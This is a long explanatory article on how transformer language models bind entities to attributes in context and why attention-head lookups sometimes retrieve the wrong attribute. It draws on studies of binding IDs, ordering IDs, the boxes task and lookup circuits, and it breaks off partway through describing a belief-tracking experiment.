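# How language models retrieve the wrong entity's attribute: binding and lookup errors in attention heads

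## The binding task and the ways it can go wrong

Entity binding is the association a language model forms, as it reads a text, between something the text mentions and a property the text gives it. Language models predict the next word from the words so far, and many questions about a text can be reduced to one such prediction. Suppose a text reads, "The apple is in Box A. The bell is in Box B. The coin is in Box C." If it continues "Box B contains the", the next word should be "bell". A model that writes "coin" has picked the right kind of word from the text, but the coin is in Box C.

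An entity is anything a text introduces and can refer to again. Here the entity is Box B, and its attribute is the bell. A model can learn the binding between them only from the text in front of it, whereas it can store a fact like the capital of France in its weights during training. State tracking means keeping bindings current when the text changes them, for instance when somebody moves the bell to Box C. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats binding as a prerequisite for state tracking. Ordinary prose requires both. *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023) gives the example of a recipe in which eggs, sugar and flour go into a bowl and become a batter, which the cook then has to check for lumps.

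### What happens inside a transformer

Nearly every current language model is a transformer, a neural network that consists of a stack of similar layers. It first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and each token occupies a numbered position. For every position the network keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Leaving aside a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer as two additions:

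h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h stands for the vectors at all positions, Attn for the attention heads, and MLP for a multilayer perceptron. The MLP is a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately. Because each layer only adds to h, what an early layer writes stays available until a later layer cancels it.

Attention moves information from one position to another, which the MLP cannot do. In the box text, the last token is "the", so any information there that favours "bell" over "coin" must have come from earlier positions through attention. This is why research on lookup errors concentrates on attention heads.

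A layer contains many heads working in parallel. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices and so obtains a query q, a key k and a value v for that position. The weight that position t gives to position s is

A(t, s) = exp(q_t · k_s / √d) / Σ_r exp(q_t · k_r / √d)

where d is the length of the query and key vectors and the sum runs over position t and everything before it. This is the softmax function, which turns arbitrary scores into positive shares that add up to one. The head adds up the value vectors in those proportions, multiplies the sum by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at t.

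Suppose that at the final "the" one head has scores of 1 for "apple", 3 for "bell" and 2 for "coin", and gives other tokens negligible attention. Softmax turns these scores into shares of about 9, 67 and 24 per cent, so the head retrieves mostly the bell, with some of the coin mixed in. If the score for "coin" rises from 2 to 3.5, the coin's share becomes 59 per cent and the bell's drops to 36. Queries and keys determine where a head reads, while the value and output matrices determine what it copies. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes these two operations as completely separable, so a lookup can fail in one while the other works.

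After the last layer, the network multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix to produce a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. A model that always picks the most probable token writes "coin" rather than "bell" if the logit for "coin" is even slightly higher.

A model of this kind reads from left to right. While it processes "The bell is in Box B", it has no information about which box the question will name, so it has to store the pairing of bell and box in a form that an attention head can find later. "Lookup head" here means any attention head that selects or fetches a bound attribute once the question arrives.

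### Experiments on internal states

Attention weights show where a head reads, but the answer may not depend on what it reads there. To test whether it does, researchers replace an internal state and see whether the output changes. In an interchange intervention, the model processes two texts, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) calls the "base" and the "source". The experimenter records a state during the source run and inserts it at the corresponding place in the base run.

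The base prompt is the box text with its question about Box B. The source prompt puts a drum in Box A, an egg in Box B and a fork in Box C, and ends with a question about Box C. The experimenter copies the residual stream at the final "the", at some middle layer, from source to base. If the model answers "fork", the copied state held the object itself. If it answers "coin", the object in the base's Box C, the state held only a reference, to Box C or to the third place in the list, and later layers resolved that reference against the base text. If it still answers "bell", the state at that position and layer did not yet determine the answer. Tang and colleagues swapped in new objects to distinguish positional information from the object's identity.

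Effects are seldom all or nothing. Where both texts contain the same objects and differ only in the box they ask about, a common measure, which Barez and colleagues set out in their survey, is

(M_patched − M_base) / (M_source − M_base)

with M standing for, say, the logit of "coin" minus the logit of "bell". A value near 1 means that the replaced state carries most of the difference between the two runs, and a value near 0 means that it carries little. The measure can also exceed 1 or fall below 0, and it becomes unstable when the two runs hardly differ.

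An ordinary interchange affects everything downstream of the replaced state. Path patching restricts the effect to one route, so each patch affects only a single target component (*How to use and interpret activation patching*, 2024). On the box text, an experimenter could take a head that is active at "Box B" in the question, replace its output with its output from a run about Box C, and pass the replacement to one later head while every other component receives the original. If the answer shifts towards "coin", the earlier head feeds the later one directly. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) worked backwards from the output in this way to trace a chain of heads in the open model Llama-7B. They scored each route by the relative change in the probability of the correct word, (p_patched − p_original) / p_original, and kept the routes with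 the most negative scores.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's recorded internal states, for example to predict which object Box B holds from the vector at the final "the". Probes don't change the model and measure only how well a linear boundary can separate the classes, as *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) explains. High accuracy therefore shows that the information can be extracted, but not that the model uses it. An interchange intervention is one way to test whether it does.

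Probe accuracy can also overstate a model's ability when the test items are easy. Kim and Schuster re-examined a 2021 experiment by Li, Nye and Andreas, in which a probe on T5 and BART recovered the contents of 75 to 76 per cent of beakers after instructions to pour, mix or drain. In 62.7 per cent of cases the beaker was still in its initial state, and in another 24.9 per cent it had been emptied, which a single word such as "drain" can reveal. In the remaining 12.4 per cent of cases, the probe's accuracy was 3.1 per cent.

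All of these methods need access to a model's internals, so the mechanistic evidence on binding comes mostly from open-weight models. It also comes mostly from short synthetic texts, where an experimenter can change one word and know what the answer should become.

### The boxes task

Kim and Schuster responded to the beaker problem with a test that has fewer shortcuts, the boxes task, which has since become standard in this research. A program generates a world of seven boxes, each with up to three everyday objects from a list of 100. The text first lists the contents of every box and then describes up to twelve operations. "Put" adds a new object to a box, "remove" takes one out, and "move" transfers one from box to box. The text ends with "Box N contains", and the model has to complete it. In one item, Box 6 starts with a glass and a knife. The glass then goes to Box 4 and a guitar arrives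 from Box 2, so the right completion is the guitar and the knife.

The data set has 2,200 such scenarios, with a question about each box before the first operation and after every operation, for a total of 91 questions per scenario. A completion counts as correct only if it names every object in the box and no others, in any order. Objects are placed at random, so a model cannot rely on what usually goes where, as it could with eggs and bowls. No operation empties a whole box, so a model cannot infer the answer from a single verb. Kim and Schuster also reported accuracy by the number of operations that had affected the box in question. If no operation has affected the box, a model can answer correctly by copying from the opening list.

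Much of the work on attention heads uses a simpler version without any operations. Prakash and colleagues gave each of the seven boxes a letter and one object, and reversed the word order, so that the text states "The apple is in Box F" and then asks what Box F contains. With the original order, a model could answer by finding the earlier "Box F contains the" and copying what follows. Llama-7B answered 66 per cent of the reversed items correctly, against 14 per cent by chance. In *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024) tested the same model on the original task and measured 97.9 per cent accuracy on boxes that no operation had affected and 4.3 per cent on the others. Their set-up also used worked examples in the prompt and constrained the output format, but the gap between 66 and 97.9 per cent suggests that some apparent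 success at binding is phrase copying.

In early tests on the boxes task, in 2023, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 and Google's Flan-T5 mostly repeated a box's initial contents. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 model text-davinci-003 consistently beat a baseline that guessed among objects from the same clauses as the box, and it still gave the exact contents in more than a quarter of cases after seven operations. Across six OpenAI models, those whose training data included code did better, including one that was not tuned on human feedback. Kim and Schuster suggested that code might train this ability because understanding a program requires tracking its variables.

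OpenAI had disclosed little about those models, so Kim and colleagues compared open models with versions of the same models that had been further trained on code. Code Llama clearly outperformed Llama 2 at 13 and 70 billion parameters but only slightly at 7 billion, and DeepSeek-Coder outperformed DeepSeek. Further training on mathematics brought no consistent gain. The mathematics comparison is a weak control, though, because the code models had more training than their base models, and one of the mathematics data sets was about a hundredth the size of Code Llama's 500 billion tokens of code.

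The finding now seems specific to models of that period and to a rather program-like test. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, used short stories about people tidying a room and asked where an object ended up. When the task was to choose between two continuations, a model with 410 million parameters reached human accuracy, and Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 models in the 70-billion-parameter class had near-perfect accuracy at every level of complexity. Both of the smaller model families in the study had some code in their training data, so it is still unclear whether tracking could develop without any.

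### Kinds of wrong answer

An accuracy figure combines mistakes that probably have different causes. If the three-box text continues with "Remove the bell from Box B. Put the drum into Box B.", the correct answer for Box B becomes "drum". Answering "coin" is a misbinding, because the text gives that attribute to a different entity. Answering "bell" is an old-value error, because it gives an attribute the right entity had before it was replaced. A model might also answer "hammer", which appears nowhere in the text, or write something that isn't an object, such as another box label or the start of an unrelated sentence.

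The mix of these errors varies a lot between models. GPT-3 and Flan-T5 mostly made old-value errors, repeating the box's initial contents. When Kim and Schuster trained a T5 network on the task without pretraining, it almost always answered that the box was empty. That answer has the right form but names no object, so it fits the four classes poorly. If another box in the text is empty, the answer also counts as a misbinding.

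Move operations cause a worse overlap between error classes. If the text moves the bell from Box B to Box C and the model still places it in Box B, "bell" is both the old content of Box B and the current content of Box C. An analyst has to decide which class takes precedence, or use test items in which the old object leaves the scene. When a box holds several objects, the model can also give a partly correct answer by leaving out one object or adding an extra one, and all-or-nothing scoring counts this the same as any other failure.

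The test format also affects which errors can be counted. Kim and colleagues found that smaller models often broke the required format or skipped boxes, so they forced the output into a fixed pattern, which prevents most answers of the wrong kind. The two-way choice in Drożdż and Heilbron's study permits only one type of error. Any estimate of how many wrong answers are misbindings therefore depends on the model, the text format and the way the answer is elicited.

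### Where a misbinding can arise

If the model reads the original three-box text and answers "coin" for Box B, the error may have occurred during reading. The model had to mark the bell and Box B as belonging together, perhaps through a binding ID, an internal tag that both share and that does not depend on the words themselves. If the tags for Box B and Box C were too similar, or the coin received the wrong tag, the model could answer "coin" even if every later step worked correctly.

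Alternatively, the tags may have been correct and the model chose the wrong address, meaning the wrong tag. At the end of the text, it has to turn the words "Box B" into a pointer that matches the address at one earlier word. Softmax compares all the candidates at once, so even a small error in the pointer can make the model select the wrong one. In the numerical example above, raising one score by 1.5 gave the coin the largest share of attention.

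The head may also attend to the right word but copy its content poorly. The value and output matrices copy this content, called the payload, to the final position. If the copy of "bell" is weak, it raises the logit for "bell" only a little, and contributions from other heads can then give "coin" the higher logit. The copy can also include information about the apple, which earlier heads may have written into the residual stream at "bell". They cannot have written anything there about the coin, because the coin appears later in the prompt.

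Finally, the lookup head can correctly write "bell" to the final position and the model can still give the wrong answer. Later heads and MLPs also add to the same vector, and their contributions may outweigh or cancel what the lookup head wrote. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads delete information by reading it and writing out its negative. After such a failure, a probe on the middle layers could still detect "bell" even though the model outputs "coin".

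The output is the same word in each case, so the wrong answer alone does not identify the stage that failed. Kim and Schuster acknowledged a similar limit in their study. From behaviour alone, they could not rule out that some other capacity, such as interpreting complex sentences, accounted for the differences between models. Interventions narrow the possibilities, but it is easy to infer too much from a repair. An experimenter might overwrite the middle-layer state at the final "the" with one from a run that answered "bell" correctly. If the error disappears, the later layers can produce the right answer from a good state. The error could still have come from a bad tag, a wrong address or a poor copy, because the new state replaces the effects of all three.

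## How a model tags an entity and its attribute as belonging together

In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) found evidence that a model given "the bell is in Box B" marks both "bell" and "B" with a shared abstract tag, the binding ID, and later looks up the attribute whose tag matches. A more direct method would be to write "bell" into the state at "B".

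### The binding ID mechanism

Most of their experiments use short texts about where people live. A typical one places Alice in the French capital and Bob in the Thai one, naming only the countries, and the question is which city Bob lives in. The right answer is Bangkok, so the model has to retrieve "Thailand" from the text and recall its capital from training. Feng and Steinhardt propose that the retrieval has four steps:

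1. The model gives each pair a tag that does not depend on the words in the pair. The tags count from 0, so Alice and France get tag 0, and Bob and Thailand get tag 1.
2. The state at each person's name encodes the name and the tag.
3. The state at each country encodes the country and the tag.
4. When the question names Bob, the model retrieves the attribute that has the same tag as Bob.

Two binding functions describe the stored states. Γ_E(e, k) is the state for entity e with tag k, and Γ_A(a, k) is the state for attribute a with tag k. The account makes the strong claim that only the content and tag in these states affect the answer. If an experimenter could set the state at "France" to Γ_A(France, 1) and the state at "Thailand" to Γ_A(Thailand, 0), the model should answer that Alice lives in Bangkok.

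### Transplanting and moving the states

Feng and Steinhardt tested two predictions with interchange interventions on LLaMA-30b, using 100 sampled texts. They replaced the state at a word in every layer and held the states at the other entity and attribute words fixed. For entities they also replaced the state at the following token, which also carried binding information. Because they froze the rest of the text, the experiments concern how a model uses a stored binding, not how it forms one.

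The first prediction, factorizability, is that a state copied from one text will work in another. Suppose a second text puts Carol in the capital of Italy, and the experimenter copies the state at "Italy" over the state at "France". If the copied state contains only "Italy" and tag 0, the model should place Alice in Rome. If it contained Carol's name, it would still be linked to her, and the model would find no attribute for Alice. In the experiments, the model assigned high probability to the copied attribute, and the other pair was unaffected. When both an entity and its attribute were replaced, the model answered a question about the new entity with the new attribute. When asked about the old entity, whose state was gone, it assigned roughly equal probabilities to all the candidates.

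Position independence is the prediction that the model matches words by their tags, not their positions. LLaMA models encode a token's position by rotating the queries and keys in each layer by an angle that depends on the position, rather than by adding it to the residual stream. An experimenter can therefore change a hidden state's apparent position by altering the rotation. Feng and Steinhardt moved the hidden states for the two people past each other, one token at a time, until they had swapped positions, and then did the same with the countries. If the model paired each person with the nearest country, its answers should have reversed. Instead, the log probabilities barely changed when the people were moved and changed only slightly when the countries were moved.

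That small difference is relevant to errors because a country that appeared later in the text gained probability whichever person the question named. Feng and Steinhardt treat this as a bias, which could arise because this way of encoding position tends to reduce attention to distant tokens. They correct for it by subtracting each attribute's median log probability before scoring, and their accuracy figures include this correction. The correction makes sense for finding where a binding is stored, but it removes one possible cause of wrong answers. Without it, a model might favour the later country even if every tag is correct.

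Models do not always use this mechanism. In a multiple-choice task, the text first assigns letters to two options, such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", and then asks the model to classify a film review. LLaMA-30b could not do this task, so Feng and Steinhardt used an instruction-tuned model, tulu-13b. They took a second text with the letters reversed and copied from it only the states at the last fragment of an option, "ative", and at the white space after it. This changed the chosen letter almost every time, although the tokens at those positions were identical in both texts. The model had apparently stored the letter directly in the option's state.

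### Exchanging only the tags

Transplanting a whole state changes its content along with its tag. To change the tag alone, Feng and Steinhardt assumed that the binding functions are sums:

Γ_E(e, k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

Γ_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

The vectors f_E(e) and f_A(a) stand for the content, while b_E(k) and b_A(k) stand for the tag. An entity and its attribute therefore share the number k but not necessarily the same vector. The tag vectors themselves are not observable, but their differences are. The difference for attributes is

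Δ_A(1) = b_A(1) − b_A(0)

and Feng and Steinhardt estimated it from 500 samples, by averaging the state at the second country minus the state at the first. The countries vary at random, so their content cancels out in the average.

In the example, the state at "France" is f_A(France) + b_A(0) and the state at "Thailand" is f_A(Thailand) + b_A(1). Adding Δ_A(1) to the first and subtracting it from the second gives

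at "France": f_A(France) + b_A(1)

at "Thailand": f_A(Thailand) + b_A(0)

The words, their order and the states at "Alice" and "Bob" are unchanged. A question about Alice still leads to tag 0, but tag 0 now belongs to Thailand, so the model should answer "Bangkok". Swapping the tags is the only cause of this misbinding. Swapping the tags of Alice and Bob instead should have the same effect, and swapping both pairs should restore the right answer.

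All of these predictions held. The table gives the percentage of answers that were correct according to the original text. The last two columns come from a harder task for LLaMA-65b, in which the question links each city to a colour and asks which colour a person likes.

| Tags exchanged | City, first person | City, second person | Colour, first person | Colour, second person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
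| None | 99 | 100 | 73 | 79 |
| Attributes | 0 | 3 | 25 | 28 |
| Entities | 0 | 1 | 24 | 26 |
| Both | 97 | 99 | 71 | 77 |

Random vectors of the same length had no effect on the city task, where accuracy stayed at 97 per cent or above. The scoring compares only the two people's attributes, so an accuracy of 3 per cent means that the model ranked the other person's city higher 97 per cent of the time. The colour results are nearly as strong, though they look weaker. After the attribute tags were swapped, the model ranked the other person's colour higher in 75 and 72 per cent of cases, about as often as it had ranked the right one higher before.

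Tag differences estimated on one kind of text also work on others. Using texts with three pairs each, Feng and Steinhardt removed the tags from the capitals task, which reduced accuracy to about chance (33 per cent). They then added tag differences estimated on other tasks. Differences from sentences about who likes which fruit restored accuracy to 80 per cent, and those from sentences about coloured shapes to 71 per cent, compared with 88 per cent for the capitals task's own differences. Differences from a version that names all the people and then all the countries, joined by "respectively", reached 87 per cent, so the tag does not depend on entity and attribute sharing a clause. Only differences from short biographies, whose attributes are about a sentence long, did much worse, at 47 per cent. The interventions worked better in larger models of the LLaMA and Pythia families.

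### When two tags lie close together

If tags are vectors, some pairs of tags may be easier to tell apart than others. Feng and Steinhardt examined this in LLaMA-13b. They first gave both entity-attribute pairs in a text the same tag, which reduced accuracy to chance. Then they added to each pair a new vector from a plane that contains the natural differences between the first, second and third tags. They held one pair's vector fixed and moved the other's across the plane.

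Accuracy was close to 50 per cent, the rate expected from guessing between two answers, when the two vectors nearly coincided. It was consistently high when they were far apart, even for combinations well outside the region between the natural tags. The model can evidently use almost any two vectors in this plane as tags, rather than only a fixed set, as long as they are far enough apart.

The attention formula makes it plausible that similar tags lead to lookup errors. For a query q, if the right word has key k_1 and a competitor has key k_2, their scores differ by q · (k_1 − k_2) / √d. As the tags' contributions to the two keys become more alike, this difference shrinks, and a small disturbance can put the competitor ahead. Feng and Steinhardt speculated that certain attention heads make this comparison. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026),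 Lee, Belinkov and colleagues later found a signal for order in the queries and keys of such heads, usually with only two or three dimensions.

*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) measured the pointer, the other side of the match. It used prompts with lists of facts, such as who eats what, and recorded the state at the last token, then averaged how that state changes when the question switches from one fact to another. Adding this average change to the state for a question about a new list moved the answer to the corresponding fact in that list. With four facts, it selected the intended one in 84 per cent of cases in Qwen2.5-7B, 54 per cent in Gemma-3-4B and 36 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. Adding random directions almost never selected the intended fact.

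The pointers for successive facts form a chain, and its later links are shorter. In lists of eight facts, the distance between the last two pointers was 0.44 times the distance between the first two in Qwen, 0.13 times in Gemma and 0.25 times in Llama. Zhou also derives what crowding should do. Suppose that a pointer misses its target by random noise of standard deviation σ in each direction, and that the model reads whichever of n facts has the nearest pointer. If the nearest rival lies at distance d, the probability P of reaching the right fact satisfies

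1 − (n − 1) · Φ̄(d/2σ) ≤ P ≤ 1 − Φ̄(d/2σ)

where Φ̄(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. For eight facts and a rival at 4σ, this gives between 84 and 98 per cent. At 2σ, the upper limit is already down to 84 per cent.

Distance to the nearest rival predicted how often the edits reached their target, with an R² of 0.82 over 54 pointers. But these failures came from averaged edits. When Zhou inserted the state the model forms for the intended question, the answer was usually right at every list length. The model's own pointers therefore seem precise enough for lists of eight. Crowding is a reason to expect misbindings in harder cases, but it has not yet been observed to cause them.

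### Tags and the order of mention

Estimating Δ_A(1) by subtracting the first country's state from the second's removes the countries but keeps everything else that differs between first and second place, so the "tag" could simply be a count. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, argue that it largely is one, which they call an ordering ID.

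In a list with one object per box, the k-th object is always in the k-th box, so a tag for "these belong together" pairs the same objects and boxes as a tag for "these both came k-th". A count would also suit a model that reads from left to right. In "The bell is in Box B", the state at "bell" cannot contain anything about Box B, which comes later. It can contain the information that the bell is the second object, and if Box B is the second box, the two match without either having referred to the other.

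Dai and colleagues gave Llama2-7B lists of seven objects in seven boxes and recorded the model's hidden state at the box label in the question. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers, most clearly layer 8, the states for the boxes lined up along one direction in the order the text introduced the boxes. Llama3-8B, Qwen1.5 and Pythia showed a similar pattern.

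To test whether the model uses this direction, they edited the state x at the label of the first box:

x* = x + α Bᵀ(Bx + βv)

Here B projects a state onto the subspace, v is the size of one step, β is the number of steps, and α scales the edit. One list placed coffee in Box Z, followed by a stone, a map, a coat, a string, a watch and meat in six other boxes. Asked about Box Z, the edited model gave these answers:

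| Steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | stone | map | map | string | watch | meat |

The map appears twice, and the coat never appears. Dai and colleagues explain this by saying that each ordering ID covers a range on the line, so a fixed step sometimes stays within one range and sometimes skips the next. On average over 1,000 texts, the k-th object after the first gained most at about k steps.

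Several controls separate order from token position. Filler such as "I will find out that" at the start of the text shifts every position but leaves the order unchanged, and its length had almost no correlation with the value along the direction. Dai and colleagues also inserted a run of interjections ("ah, ah") after the first pair. The edits still moved the answer to the next objects, whereas one step should have pointed into the interjections if the direction encoded position. The direction also remained when they repeated a fixed statement about one box, which let them compare boxes with the same token position but different places in the order.

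Separating order from binding is harder. Dai and colleagues rewrote the lists so that no object was in a box, with the apple in view, Box E somewhere else, and the bell and Box F scattered around. Objects and boxes of the same rank still had strongly correlated values along the direction, only slightly less so than in the original lists. They conclude that the direction mainly encodes order and contains little information about whether a relation holds. They also put seven objects into two, three or five boxes, so that the third object could be in the first box. Related pairs still tended to lie closer together than arbitrary pairs. This suggests that the model adjusts the count to the boxes, but the ranks of objects and boxes still rise together in such lists, so the test doesn't fully separate order from binding.

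Zhou found a case that separates the order of names from the order of facts more cleanly. If Alice and Bob eat the apple and Carol eats the pear, Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. When the two orders differed, the model's state at the end of the question was closer to the typical state for the fact's rank in 96 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Edits that followed the order of names never produced the answer predicted by that order. The model therefore seems to count statements rather than names.

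Both of these studies looked at states in the question, and Dai and colleagues acknowledge that theirs does not show how the model encodes order while reading the list. They studied this in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026), using texts that give each person several attributes, such as a birthplace and a current home. In Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the state at each attribute word contained two numbers, one for the entity and one for the relation, forming a grid. When they moved an attribute's state across this grid, the attribute's logit was highest inside its own cell and fell smoothly with distance from the centre. A small error in the tag therefore weakens the correct answer before another one replaces it. The grid also placed attributes with similar relations closer together, which might make two attributes of the same person easier to confuse.

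### From induced errors to natural ones

These interventions show that a wrong tag or a wrong pointer is enough to cause a misbinding. The pointer can cause one by itself, because editing the box label in the question left every tag in the list unchanged. The experiments do not show how often either fault occurs naturally. They mostly start from questions that the model answers correctly, and they move a tag the full distance to another tag. To test natural errors, an experimenter could take a question that the model gets wrong, restore only the tag at the attribute, and see whether the model then answers correctly.

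Some evidence counts against the simplest version of the idea, that models mix up entities with similar internal states. In *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave models lists that assign a task to each entity, followed by 256 tokens of filler and a question about one entity. An entity's place in the list predicted the models' errors with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding the overlap between the entities' vectors as a predictor raised the AUROC by less than 0.005 in all seven models. The overlap also didn't predict which wrong task a model would name. When models failed, they named the task of the entity with the most similar vector 12 to 19 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent expected by chance.

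This result is evidence against overlap between whole entity vectors, but weaker evidence against overlap between tags. Two entity vectors can be similar because the words are similar, and the tag may be only a small part of each vector. Measuring only the binding subspace could give a different result.

Accuracy figures cannot settle the matter either, as Ravulapalli and Chadha show with a simple model. Let s be the probability that the model has kept the right binding, a the probability that it then retrieves it, and b the probability of a lucky guess. Accuracy is

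p = b + (1 − b) · s · a

With b = 0.04, an accuracy of 52 per cent requires s · a = 0.5. The model might have lost half of the bindings and retrieved the rest perfectly (s = 0.5, a = 1), or kept all of them and failed to retrieve half (s = 1, a = 0.5). At least some errors seem to be retrieval failures. In *Legible Failures* (2026), a linear probe recovered the correct pairing on about 32 per cent of the questions that models had answered wrongly, against a baseline of 12.5 per cent.

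## The attention heads that look up the attribute

Attention heads retrieve the attribute, and in a 2024 study of Llama-7B, Prakash and colleagues mapped the heads involved as a circuit, a set of heads at particular token positions that together produce the answer. They searched only among attention heads and left every MLP in place. They found 90 candidates by path patching, then dropped those that contributed less than 1 per cent to the circuit's accuracy, which left 72 in four groups. A few heads work at several positions and appear in more than one group, so the circuit uses 67 distinct heads out of the model's 1,024.

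### Four groups of heads in Llama-7B

The last column of the table gives the whole model's percentage accuracy after the experimenters disable one group of heads. With all heads working, accuracy is 66 per cent.

| Group | Heads | Layers | Acts at | Attends mainly to | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure readers | 5 | 8–12 | box label in the list | words in the same statement | 58 |
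| Position detectors | 20 | 1–13 | box label in the question | the same label in the list | 4 |
| Position transmitters | 7 | 11–19 | last token | box label in the question | 23 |
| Value fetchers | 40 | 14–29 | last token | the right object | 19 |

In the three-box text, the statement "The bell is in Box B" answers the question about Box B. At the label in this statement, the structure readers collect information from the statement and add it to the label's state. At the label in the question, the position detectors attend back to the label's first occurrence and copy mainly the statement's place in the list, which here is second. At the final "the", the position transmitters attend to the label in the question and copy this place into the state from which the model predicts the next word. The value fetchers' queries at the same token now match "bell", so these heads attend to that word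 and copy it to the output.

An earlier head can influence a later one through its values, which changes what the later head copies, or through its query, which changes where it attends. The first two links in this circuit run through values and the last runs through the query. A fault in any of the first three groups would therefore reach the value fetchers as a query that matches the wrong word. The object goes from "bell" to the last token without passing through a box label. Prakash and colleagues confirmed this route by blocking attention between pairs of positions. Accuracy depended on the last token attending to the question's label in early layers and to the object in later ones, while blocking a randomly chosen position did not reduce accuracy.

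The chain is more complicated than this account suggests. Six of the position detectors are in layers 1 to 7, before the first structure reader, so their information must come from elsewhere. Disabling the structure readers also causes a drop of only 8 points.

Prakash and colleagues used interchange interventions to find out what each group passes on. As in the earlier example with the drum, the egg and the fork, the answer "fork" would mean that a group carries the object, and the answer "coin" would mean that it carries the place. The researchers trained a mask to find the heads in each group that best produced each predicted answer. All 40 value fetchers carried the object, while 5 of the 7 transmitters and 14 of the 20 detectors carried the place. The structure readers fitted none of the hypotheses, so their name is based only on where they attend.

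The transmitted "place" seems to be a count of statements. In another test, the experimenters altered the source text and measured how often the model named the object that would be correct if the change had no effect (chance is about 14 per cent). The figure was 35 per cent with random text at the start and 38 per cent with extra words between object and box. It fell to 25 per cent with an extra box statement at the start, 20 per cent with extra box labels before the relevant statement, and 18 per cent when the source text said that the object was not in the box. This pattern resembles an ordering ID that also depends on the stated relation. Even the highest figure is low, so other signals probably help to guide the value fetchers.

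### How much of the accuracy the circuit recovers

Prakash and colleagues tested the circuit by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average output. They then ran the circuit unchanged in three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B. Two of these, Goat and FLoat, had the same arithmetic training, but Goat's used low-rank adaptation, which trains small added matrices, while FLoat's changed the model's own weights.

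| Model | Further training | Whole model | Circuit alone | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 66 | 66 | 100 |
| Vicuna-7B | user conversations | 67 | 65 | 97 |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic | 82 | 73 | 89 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic | 82 | 72 | 88 |

Random circuits of the same size scored 0 or 1 per cent, so 72 arbitrary heads cannot do the task. The circuit fully recovers Llama-7B's performance but is still incomplete. When the experimenters disabled the value fetchers, the whole model kept 19 per cent accuracy, while the circuit alone fell to zero, so other heads can evidently do some of the same work. Some may be backup heads, which become active only when the usual ones are missing.

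### What arithmetic training changed

Arithmetic training raised accuracy on the boxes task from 66 to 82 per cent, although the training data contained no boxes. Much of the gain came from the existing heads. The original circuit reaches 72 or 73 per cent accuracy when run alone in Goat or FLoat, which is higher than the full Llama-7B. The rest of the gain requires additional heads. A new search in each model found a circuit of 175 heads, with the same four groups at the same token positions. Prakash and colleagues describe these larger circuits as approximate supersets of the original. Goat's includes 54 of the original 72 entries.

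They then ran Llama-7B and a fine-tuned model, either Goat or FLoat, on the same text and copied head outputs from the fine-tuned model into Llama-7B. With the value fetchers' outputs copied, Llama-7B matched the fine-tuned model's accuracy. Copying the position transmitters' outputs also raised its accuracy substantially.

The first result is only weak evidence about where Llama-7B goes wrong, because the value fetchers' output already contains the object, and replacing it would repair a fault at any earlier step. The second result is more informative because Llama-7B still has to fetch the object with its own value fetchers. It suggests that some errors arise because the reference reaching those heads is weak or wrong. But a stronger reference might also compensate for poor value fetchers, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

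Other errors seem to come from heads outside the circuit. When Prakash and colleagues ran Goat's circuit in Llama-7B and disabled everything outside it, accuracy rose from 66 to 77 per cent. In Vicuna, it rose from 67 to 76 per cent. The disabled heads had therefore been causing more wrong answers than they prevented. The researchers speculate that these include "negative heads", which work against the correct object.

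### The lookup as pointer dereferencing

In programming, a pointer is a stored reference to a place in memory, and dereferencing it means fetching what is stored there. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes the model's lookup in these terms and calls it a lookback.

A lookback starts with a reference, such as an ordering ID, at some early token. Attention copies it to two places. One copy, the address, goes into the state of an earlier word, beside the payload that the model may use later. The other copy, the pointer, goes to the later token where the model uses the payload. The pointer shapes a head's query at that token, while the address shapes the key at the earlier word. The pointer and address can be different vectors, as long as the query and key match well enough for the head to attend to the earlier word. The head's value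 and output matrices then carry the payload to the later token.

The model can thus store an address alongside any information that may be useful later, and form a pointer only when it reaches the question.

### Bob's beer and Carla's coffee

Prakash and colleagues tested the account on short stories about what characters believe. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither can see what the other does, and the instructions tell the model to answer "unknown" when a character has no information. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains. The main experiments used Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

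Bob, the bottle and the beer are each the first of their kind in the story, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are each the second. The model needs two lookbacks to get from the question to the drink:

1. The binding lookback uses the pair "second character, second object" as its reference. The state at "coffee" holds this pair as an address, and the last token of the prompt holds it as a pointer. The payload is another reference, "second drink".
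2. The answer lookback uses "second drink" as its pointer. The matching address is again at "coffee", and this time the payload is the word itself.

The experimenters worked backwards from the second step. They wrote a second story in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea, and then Bob fills his bottle with another new drink. The question stays the same, so the answer for the second story is "tea". They then copied the state at the last token, a colon, from the run on the second story into the run on the first.

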